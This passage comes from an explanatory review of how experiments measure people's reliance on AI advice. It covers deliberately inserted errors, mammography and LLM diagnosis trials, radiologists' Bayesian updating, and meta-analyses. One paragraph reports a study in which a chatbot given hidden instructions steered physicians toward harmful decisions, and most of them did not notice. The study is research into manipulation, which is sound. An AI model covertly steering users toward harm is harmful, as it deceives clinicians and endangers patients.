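The person in the 100-case table departs from the AI's answer 24 times, so her accuracy could be from 46% to 94%. Her actual accuracy of 64% means she corrected the AI nine times and wrongly rejected its answer 15 times, which matches the table. A researcher could work out these two counts without any initial answers.

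The same accuracy can result from very different behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time. People who agree with it half the time, at random, get 50% right. One type of explanation reduces agreement to 30%, but people agree only when the AI is right. Another increases agreement to 90%, but people are wrong every time they disagree. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so the two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

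Someone who departed from the AI's answers at random in 24% of cases would be right 60.4% of the time (0.76 × 70% + 0.24 × 30%). The person in the example does better, although her d′ is zero, because her departures follow her own initial answers, which were right 60% of the time. So a result above this chance level shows that people brought some knowledge of their own to the task, but not that they could judge the advice. Only a design with initial answers or an unaided group can separate the two.

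Schoeffer and colleagues also define a score for the quality of reliance, Q, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given level of agreement with the AI to 1 for the best. In the example, Q is (64 − 46) ÷ (94 − 46) = 0.375. They describe Q as independent of the AI's accuracy and so suitable for comparing studies. This seems mistaken, because the formula includes the AI's accuracy, which affects the Q that people would get by chance. Q was 0.22 to 0.29 in one of the studies they compare and 0.50 to 0.53 in another. If people had departed from the advice at random, Q would have been about 0.33 in the first study and 0.43 in the second, so part of the gap doesn't reflect how well people chose.

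Their framework also limits how often people can override a good AI and still improve on it. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases. Someone who overrides it more than 20 times can correct at most 10 mistakes and must reject more than 10 right answers, so she will do worse than the AI however well she chooses which answers to override.

In small samples, people can also beat the AI by luck. Suppose an AI is right on seven of 10 cases and a person departs from its answer on three cases chosen at random. She beats the AI if at least two of those three are its mistakes, which has a probability of 18%. Even with 100 cases, the probability that she beats the AI is about 31% if it is right on 60 and she departs from it on five chosen at random.

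## Inserting deliberately wrong advice

To learn how people respond to wrong advice, an experimenter needs many examples of it, but a good AI makes few mistakes. If an AI is right 95% of the time and each participant judges 20 cases, participants will see one wrong recommendation on average, and about 36% will see none. Many experimenters therefore use inserted errors, wrong recommendations they deliberately place among the AI's advice.

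Real AI errors also tend to fall on hard cases, where people do badly too. If people score 85% when the AI is right and 50% when it is wrong, part of that gap would exist even without the advice. An experimenter who inserts the errors can assign them to cases at random. It is better still to show each case with correct advice to half the participants and with wrong advice to the other half, because the comparison then involves the same cases.

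### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a widely cited experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

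| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers were less affected, but even the most experienced group did far worse with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. This gap combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and the experiment can't separate the two because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions.

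Each radiologist's two scores also come from different mammograms, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the gap. A wrong rating did not necessarily match the AI's, because BI-RADS has several categories.

Other experiments record a baseline before participants see the advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by almost 6.

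In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers of brain scans also worked both with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group produced only 30 such readings per condition, so the result doesn't prove that experts are immune to wrong advice. But comparing wrong advice with no advice is a fairer test of the harm it does than comparing it with correct advice.

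### Selecting real errors or writing new ones

An experimenter can collect an AI's real mistakes and overrepresent them in the test. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) chose 60 mammography cases so that a commercial AI was wrong on 28. It had missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in the other 14. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme judged all 60 cases alone, then again with the AI six weeks later.

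On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. On the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, they did better with its help, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% alone. These healthy cases were hard for people even without the AI, but a researcher who had skipped the unaided round would have seen only that readers got most of them wrong with false alarms on the screen, and would probably have blamed the AI.

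Readers may have improved partly because the AI attached a suspicion score to each alarm. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the three alarms on a normal mammogram had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, although all the readers were also seeing the cases for the second time.

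Real errors can be difficult to interpret when the AI's mistake is an omission. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians to each diagnose five cases of rare blood diseases. The physicians gave a diagnosis, saw ten suggestions from the language model ChatGPT-o1, and answered again. They then read the model's reasoning and gave a third answer. Yu and colleagues called the output "biased" if the list lacked the correct diagnosis, so these errors were the model's own.

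The odds that a physician's second answer was "unchanged or declined" were 46 times as high with a biased list as with a good one. This is not strong evidence that the model misled people, because the category combines physicians who got worse with those who stayed the same. Someone who ignored the model would count as unchanged. A list without the right diagnosis also gives a physician nothing to improve with, so a lack of improvement is unsurprising. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the figure of 46 is almost meaningless as an estimate of the effect's size.

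The physicians also rated biased output as less useful. They gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone had recognised the errors in time.

Researchers can instead write the errors themselves. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category, a change they considered plausible and not obviously wrong. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they gave their own answer first, they abandoned a correct answer for the altered advice in 61 of 180 (34%).

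These rates measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the order of advice made no difference. The 65 may include readings in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category anyway. The 61 include only readings in which the radiologist was right at first, but the 180 also include readings in which they started out wrong. If radiologists were initially right in 150 of the 180, they gave up a correct answer in 41% of those readings.

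Anyone who alters an AI's output this way should check the result against the ground truth, because some of the original recommendations will have been wrong and shifting them could make them right.

Neither using the AI's real errors nor writing false advice is clearly better. Real errors occur where the AI would actually fail, but those cases may be hard for everyone, so researchers need to compare the results with those of people working without the AI. Researchers can add written errors to any case, including easy ones that a real AI would get right. People will catch errors on those easy cases more often than they would catch real ones. Written errors can also be more persuasive than real ones, which would make people catch them less often.

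### Plausibility, severity and frequency

An absurd error mostly tests whether people are paying attention. An error that nobody could detect from the case is also a poor test of judgment, because a careful person has no more reason to reject it than a careless one. Researchers can check for this by giving the cases to comparable people without any advice. If those people rarely reach the right answer, following the wrong advice is weak evidence that someone evaluates an AI poorly.

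The severity of an error depends on its consequences. On the BI-RADS scale, a shift from 3 to 4 can change the recommendation from another scan in a few months to a biopsy, while a shift from 1 to 2 changes little, since both mean no sign of cancer. Researchers who count both shifts as one-category errors will miss this difference.

Studies that insert wrong advice may also miss harm if they score only one of the decisions it affects. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images and chose what to do next, using AI risk estimates that were sometimes misleading. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The overall fall in classification accuracy was not statistically significant, so a study that scored only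 classification could have concluded that the wrong advice did little harm.

More errors give more precise results but make the AI less realistic. The aid in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation failed on 12% of events. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the advice was wrong on 24% of cases, or 30% (12 of 40) excluding the first ten. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, it was wrong on 47%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. He concludes that the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but did not estimate the size of the effect in routine screening.

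The error rate also affects behaviour, because people who notice several mistakes may stop following the AI. Each error could therefore do more harm with a real system that rarely fails, though the total harm would probably be smaller. If people's reliance changes with the error rate, multiplying by a realistic rate is not enough to correct the result.

### The order and pattern of errors

Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to make the system credible. This put participants in a similar position to someone who has used a good tool for months before it fails. It also misled them, because the system's accuracy then dropped from 100% to 70% without warning. Some of the reliance that followed may have been a sensible response to a perfect record.

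Such a run may not have much effect. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites research in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones. An experimenter can test this by randomly assigning some participants to a run of correct advice and others to a mixed sequence.

After any such run, it is best to randomize the order of the cases for each participant. If all the errors come last, fatigue will look like an effect of wrong advice. If they come first, participants may distrust everything afterwards. People can also notice a regular pattern, such as an error on every fourth case.

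Errors can follow a rule even when trials appear in random order. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of tissue by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 images, and all ten errors were on images with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Anyone who looked closely could have learned when the AI failed. Errors scattered at random have no pattern to learn, so they are unsuitable for studying whether people learn an AI's weaknesses.

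### Consent, deception and debriefing

Participants who know that researchers have planted errors will look for them, which most users of an AI don't do. Experimenters therefore usually hide part of the design. Pesapane and colleagues did not tell the radiologists that they had altered the recommendations. Dratsch and colleagues went further and presented their own suggestions as an AI's output. Skitka and colleagues were more open and told students in advance that the aid could fail, but not when it would.

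Telling participants truthfully that the AI makes mistakes is a good compromise in most studies. It matches the warnings on many real products and leaves people free to decide how much to check. If researchers say nothing, participants may assume, for example, that an AI in a medical study has passed testing, and their reliance on it would then partly reflect trust in the researchers.

The ethics code of the American Psychological Association permits deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers must not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. An ethics board normally reviews the plan in advance. Participants can still give meaningful consent if researchers use the consent form to tell them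 what the task is, how long it takes, what the risks are, and that they will learn some details only at the end.

A doctor who receives wrong medical advice in a study could remember it and use it on a patient. The debriefing should therefore identify every wrong recommendation and give the correct answer. If participants work in the same hospital, the researchers may have to delay the debriefing until everyone has finished, so that early participants don't tell later ones about the errors. Using invented diseases avoids most of the risk to patients, but it also prevents doctors from using the medical knowledge that would normally help them catch a mistake.

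Public registration can reveal the deception to participants who look up the trial. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), from Lahore University of Management Sciences, registered a trial in Pakistan and put the number of flawed cases in a field marked as hidden. But the public summary, posted online weeks before the trial began, stated that some recommendations would contain deliberate errors.

### Flawed chatbot advice for trained physicians

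Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led that trial in 2025 and published it with his colleagues in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in the trial had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Consulting the recommendations from ChatGPT-4o was optional. Half of the physicians received the model's unmodified recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, in text that the model had generated.

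Physicians with unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. These averages cover all six cases, which understates what happened on the three with errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the whole difference came from half the cases:

(84.9 − 73.3) × 2 = 23.2 points

If the first group also averaged 84.9% on those three cases, the second group scored about 61.7% on them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If this share was the same for the flawed cases, and the errors affected only participants who consulted it, those participants lost an average of 23.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 33 percentage points.

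The assumption that the other three cases were unaffected may be wrong. A physician who caught one error might have rejected good advice on the next case, and the loss on the flawed cases would then be smaller than 23 points. Separate averages for flawed and unaltered cases would show whether this happened, and any trial that inserts errors should report those averages.

The standard deviation of the scores was 30.5 points with flawed advice and 19.7 without. If these figures describe scores on individual cases, and the unaltered cases were again unaffected, the standard deviation on the flawed cases was about 35 points. That would mean some physicians scored nearly as well as usual while others did very badly.

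The scoring system makes such a split likely. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, one of the trial's two registrations, gives 18 points for the best leading diagnosis and at most one for each supporting finding or other correct item. A physician who adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would therefore lose much of the score. The other registration gave the leading diagnosis only two points, so the same mistakes would have produced a much smaller difference under that system.

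The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice was worse than none. An earlier trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included such a group. Physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. That 42.6% is not a sound baseline for the estimated 61.7% on flawed cases, because the two trials had different participants and their scores with ordinary AI advice differed by more than 13 points.

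Sánchez notes that the trial also did not test whether training helps, because everyone had received it. Qazi's team later reused the three-in-six design to test a nudge, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Does it matter that the advice came from an AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu responded to the trial by arguing that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note may make the same mistake. If so, the trial measured the effect of misinformation, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for it.

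Researchers could settle the question by adding a group that receives the same flawed text, attributed to a human specialist. If this group did as badly as the group with the AI label, the reply would be right. If it did better, the difference would be the effect of believing that the advice came from an AI. A group without advice would be useful for other reasons, but it could not resolve this objection.

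The existing evidence mostly supports the reply. Sánchez describes an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed two drugs with no advice, with the doses other doctors had chosen, or with an AI's suggestion. Only the AI's suggestions significantly changed their prescriptions. This seems to conflict with the reply, but the two sources gave different information, and finding that one effect is significant and the other is not is not evidence that the effects differ.

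A hospital that introduces an AI with these errors will get worse diagnoses on the affected cases, whether or not a human adviser could have caused the same harm. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If the AI label is responsible, warnings about AI may help. If people are bad at rejecting any plausible wrong suggestion, they need better ways to check advice in general.

### An AI that misleads throughout

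In the experiments described so far, physicians could catch an error only by examining the case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) also showed physicians the results of their own decisions. They recruited 241 physicians online for two experiments about an invented disease and an unproven treatment, and analysed data from the 223 who passed the attention checks. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the treatment and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

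In both experiments, a patient's label had no bearing on recovery. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without treatment, so the treatment was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment.

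| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the treatment worked better for them, partly because following the labels distorted the evidence. In the first experiment, physicians left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, so they could hardly learn what happened without treatment. Because treatment worked and these patients got more of it, about 65% of them recovered, compared with 48% of the others. This difference would have made the AI's labels seem correct to anyone who looked only at who recovered.

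This can't explain the result of the second experiment, where the expected recovery rate was 70% for everyone regardless of treatment. The physicians still rated the treatment about 20 points higher for patients with the favourable label.

The ratings may partly reflect how people understood the question. In both experiments, ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting the percentage of untreated patients who recovered. The difference in ratings between the two labels is therefore more convincing evidence of the AI's influence than the ratings' distance from the correct answer.

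Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and probably assumed that someone had validated the system. In the first experiment, the physicians' ratings of the system's reliability did not predict how often they gave the treatment. The same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public in experiments that did not explicitly describe the classification as AI-based. A misleading label from another source might therefore have had the same effect.

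Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, ran a randomized experiment in which 225 physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions using the same chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions either to support correct choices or to steer the physicians towards harmful ones. The physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time when it was instructed to support correct choices and 49% of the time when it was instructed to steer them towards harm. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision while being steered towards harm, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI.

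## Comparing people who use AI with the AI alone

An AI-alone baseline is cheap to obtain, but small choices in setting it up can favour either the AI or the people.

### How to build a fair baseline

The AI should face the same cases as the participants, with the same information and the same scoring. Equal information is usually the hardest to achieve. Many medical experiments use vignettes, which are short written summaries of a patient. A clinician has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which findings to include, so the AI starts with the relevant facts. Participants read the same summary, so the comparison is a fair test of reasoning, but it doesn't test how well either gathers the facts. An AI that does well on vignettes might miss a symptom that a patient mentions only when asked. Sometimes people have more information than the AI, for example when a radiologist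 knows the patient's history and the AI has only the X-ray.

For equal scoring, the AI should answer in the same format as the participants, and graders should mark all the answers together without knowing who wrote them. If the AI may name five diagnoses but participants may name only three, the AI will look better than it is.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the experimenter should run it several times and report the spread. Extra runs don't make up for having too few cases, though. A model that answers six cases three times each produces 18 answers, but one unusual case still affects a sixth of them.

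A chatbot's score also depends on who writes the prompt. A prompt that an expert has refined shows how well the model can perform with skilled use, which may be far better than it performs for ordinary users. The expert should refine the prompt on cases outside the test, or it may be fitted to the test cases. Scoring the chatbot's replies to the participants' own prompts would also be useful. Suppose the model scores 90 with the expert's prompt and 82 with the participants' prompts, and the participants' final answers score 76. Then eight points of the 14-point gap come from prompting and six from what people did with the replies.

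### GPT-4 and diagnosis in 2023

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known comparison of this kind, a trial run in late 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 50 US physicians, about half of them still in training, to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could also use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The vignettes described real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers from its training data.

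For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group it came from.

| | Median score per case | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% | 63–84% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% | 66–87% |
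| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 82–97% |

After statistical adjustment, access to GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone clearly outscored the conventional group, by an estimated 16 points, but the size of that lead is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2 to 30) because the model's scores came from three runs on six cases.

By the standards above, the baseline was mostly fair. The AI answered the same questions as the physicians, and graders received both sets of answers mixed together. But the researchers developed the AI's prompt over several attempts, while the physicians received no training in prompting. Clinicians had also written the vignettes.

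### Why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little

All 22 physicians whose chat transcripts survived had used the tool (three transcripts were lost). That rules out simple non-use as an explanation, but the physicians may still have read the advice and rejected it. The researchers did not record initial answers, so nobody can count how often the physicians rejected a correct suggestion. Sánchez points out that the researchers tested none of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompts and attachment to a first impression.

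Another possible explanation is that physicians used GPT-4 like a search engine, asking it narrow factual questions instead of pasting in the whole case. The transcripts could show whether they did, but the published article only describes whether physicians used the tool. The results by experience are weak evidence for this explanation. GPT-4 raised scores by five points (interval −7 to 16) among physicians who already used chatbots more than once a month and lowered them by half a point (−8 to 7) among the rest, but the difference could easily be chance.

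The scoring may also have favored the model. Findings for and against the three diagnoses could earn up to 12 points, and the final diagnosis only two. A language model easily produces complete lists, whereas a physician with ten minutes per case may leave out a finding that seems too obvious to write down. The odds that the final diagnosis was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 as without it. The interval runs from 0.9 to 4.0, so this isn't good evidence of a benefit, but there could be one that would barely show in the overall score.

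### Trials with different results

Goh also led a later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which tested 92 physicians on how to manage patients rather than diagnose them, using five vignettes. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2), to about the level of GPT-4 alone. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it, and some of their gain may have come from the extra thought. The review cautions that the two trials differed in their tasks, information and scoring, so the contrast doesn't show that AI is generally better at helping with management than with diagnosis.

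The gain was much larger in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the trial in Pakistan whose participants had all trained in using AI. Access to a language model raised their scores by 27.5 points after adjustment, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it (95% interval 5.5 to 17.5).

In the 2023 trial, AI assistance closed about an eighth of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI alone (about 2 of 16 points). In the Pakistan trial, it closed about 70% (27.5 of about 39 points). The Pakistan trial can't show whether training contributed to this gain, because both groups had received it. The unaided physicians in Pakistan also scored much lower than those in the 2023 trial, which left much more room for the AI to help.

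In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients instead of reading written summaries. The patients revealed information only when asked. In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

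The assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24, but the interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the doctors could have been much better or much worse than the AI. Even the AI-alone score depended on the doctor's questions, because the AI received only the conversation that the doctor was leading. In the assisted consultations, the AI may also have influenced those questions.

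The researchers also had the AI produce diagnoses during the unassisted consultations but hid them from the doctors, a method other experimenters could copy. When the AI was wrong, its mistake matched the first diagnosis of 56% of assisted doctors and 39% of unassisted doctors. Without the hidden diagnoses, a reader might have blamed the AI for all 56%. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

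The assistant appeared to add 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and subtract eight on the easiest quarter. Some of this pattern is probably an artefact of how the researchers defined difficulty. They counted a case as hard if unassisted doctors got it wrong, and each case had only about three unassisted consultations. A case that happened to go badly without the AI would therefore count as hard and make the AI look helpful, while one that happened to go well would count as easy and make the AI look harmful.

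### Radiologists and Bayesian updating

When the AI only displays a probability, prompting can't explain a shortfall. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without such an AI, and with and without the patient's clinical history. For each patient, the radiologists stated the probability that a condition was present and whether they would follow it up. Some judged the same patients with and without the AI, either weeks apart or one reading after the other.

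Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of the participants, so using both could have improved accuracy.

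The radiologists used the AI's predictions, which moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain. By contrast, access to clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

This is a strange result, because extra information should never hurt a rational person on average. At worst, she can ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Their model is:

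log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own information)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. A perfect Bayesian has b and d both equal to 1 and judges the strength of the evidence in light of what she already knows.

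The radiologists departed from this by giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (b was smaller than d, which was close to 1). The researchers call this automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Taken by itself, the AI's prediction is four times as likely with the disease as without it. If the prediction were based on entirely new evidence, she should multiply her odds by four, which gives a probability of 50%. But suppose it is based mostly on a shadow she has already considered, so the right multiplier is only 1.5 and her answer should be 27%. If she overlooks the overlap and gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her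 odds by two, the square root of four, and arrives at 33%, which is too far towards the AI even though she underweighted it.

Agarwal and colleagues show that overlooking the overlap can make decisions worse but underweighting alone can't, because a person who underweights the AI's advice still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct only the underweighting, and in the example it would take the radiologist even further from the right answer.

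*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. Automation neglect may fade with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. This doesn't show that they had learned to combine the evidence well, because they could have agreed with the AI more often without getting better at choosing when to agree.

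### The average over many experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment had scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with AI. To combine results measured on different scales, they divided each difference by the standard deviation of the scores. This gives Hedges' g, where 0.5 means a difference of half a standard deviation.

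People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second comparison is demanding, and slightly too demanding because researchers use the same noisy results to decide which was better. When people and the AI are equally good, people with AI are compared with whichever scored higher by chance.

The average conceals a sharp split:

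| Type of experiment | People with AI against the better of people and AI (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with a study by Cabrera and others that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying bird photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help.

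To score higher on the bird task than either people alone or the AI alone, people using AI had to recognise which advice was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising good advice. When the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, those who struggle to tell right advice from wrong score lower with its help than the AI does alone. In the face-matching studies reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), people with AI never surpassed the AI's accuracy.

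The advantage of creative tasks is based on only 34 results, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. The difference plausibly arises because in creative tasks a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then picked an answer. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of how any particular system will perform.

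### Updates and a critique

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature, chose the studies and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Excluding outlying experiments reduced this gap to −0.20, which was still statistically significant.

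Only 171 of the 1,955 results (about 9%) included a score for the AI alone. Most experiments on generative AI therefore can't show whether people improved on the AI's own performance, and those that can may not be typical. There is even less evidence on doctors. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In those that also tested the model alone, doctors using the model did not always outperform it.

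Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found only ten that included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people using AI did slightly better than the better of people alone and the AI alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

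The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its advice. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when people had feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. This makes sense, since people who never learn the right answer can't find out which explanations to believe. But the 0.30 gain comes from only 24 results, its interval includes zero, and no experiment in the collection randomly varied the feedback. The objection is a good reason to run such experiments, and it means the negative average applies only to people who are new to an AI and get no feedback. It doesn't yet establish that feedback would let people using AI outperform the AI alone.

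### Who should decide when the AI alone scores higher

If people with AI score below the AI alone, their changes to its answers did more harm than good on those cases, by that measure. This matters for a hospital that keeps a doctor in charge to catch the AI's mistakes, because on average she may add more mistakes than she removes.

A higher average score doesn't by itself mean the AI should decide alone, because the average treats all mistakes alike. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. Suppose the AI alone makes eight mistakes in 100 cases, three of them dangerous, and a doctor with the AI makes 12, one of them dangerous. If an ordinary mistake counts as one unit of harm and a dangerous one as 20, the AI's mistakes add up to 5 + 3 × 20 = 65 units and the doctor's to 11 + 20 = 31. Experiments meant to inform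 this choice should report the number of each kind of mistake as well as the total.

The AI-alone baseline may also leave out part of the job. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their trial as support for diagnosis without physicians, because clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts. An AI can also outperform the average person but not everyone. In the X-ray experiment, 22% of the radiologists were more accurate than the AI.

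People and AI can also divide the work in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the best arrangement for each case, counting accuracy and the cost of the radiologist's time. Most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction, and few went to a radiologist with the AI. Many more would have gone to the two together if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. The tie-break procedure that Berger and colleagues tested on ten datasets also keeps the first judgments separate. It narrowed the gap where advised people did worse than the AI and increased their lead where they did better.

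Some decisions need a person for reasons other than accuracy, such as a law that requires human oversight or the need for someone to be accountable for the result. If full automation isn't an option, comparing people who use AI with unaided people matters more in practice than comparing them with the AI alone. On average, people perform better with AI than without it.

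## Measuring reliance on an assistant that converses

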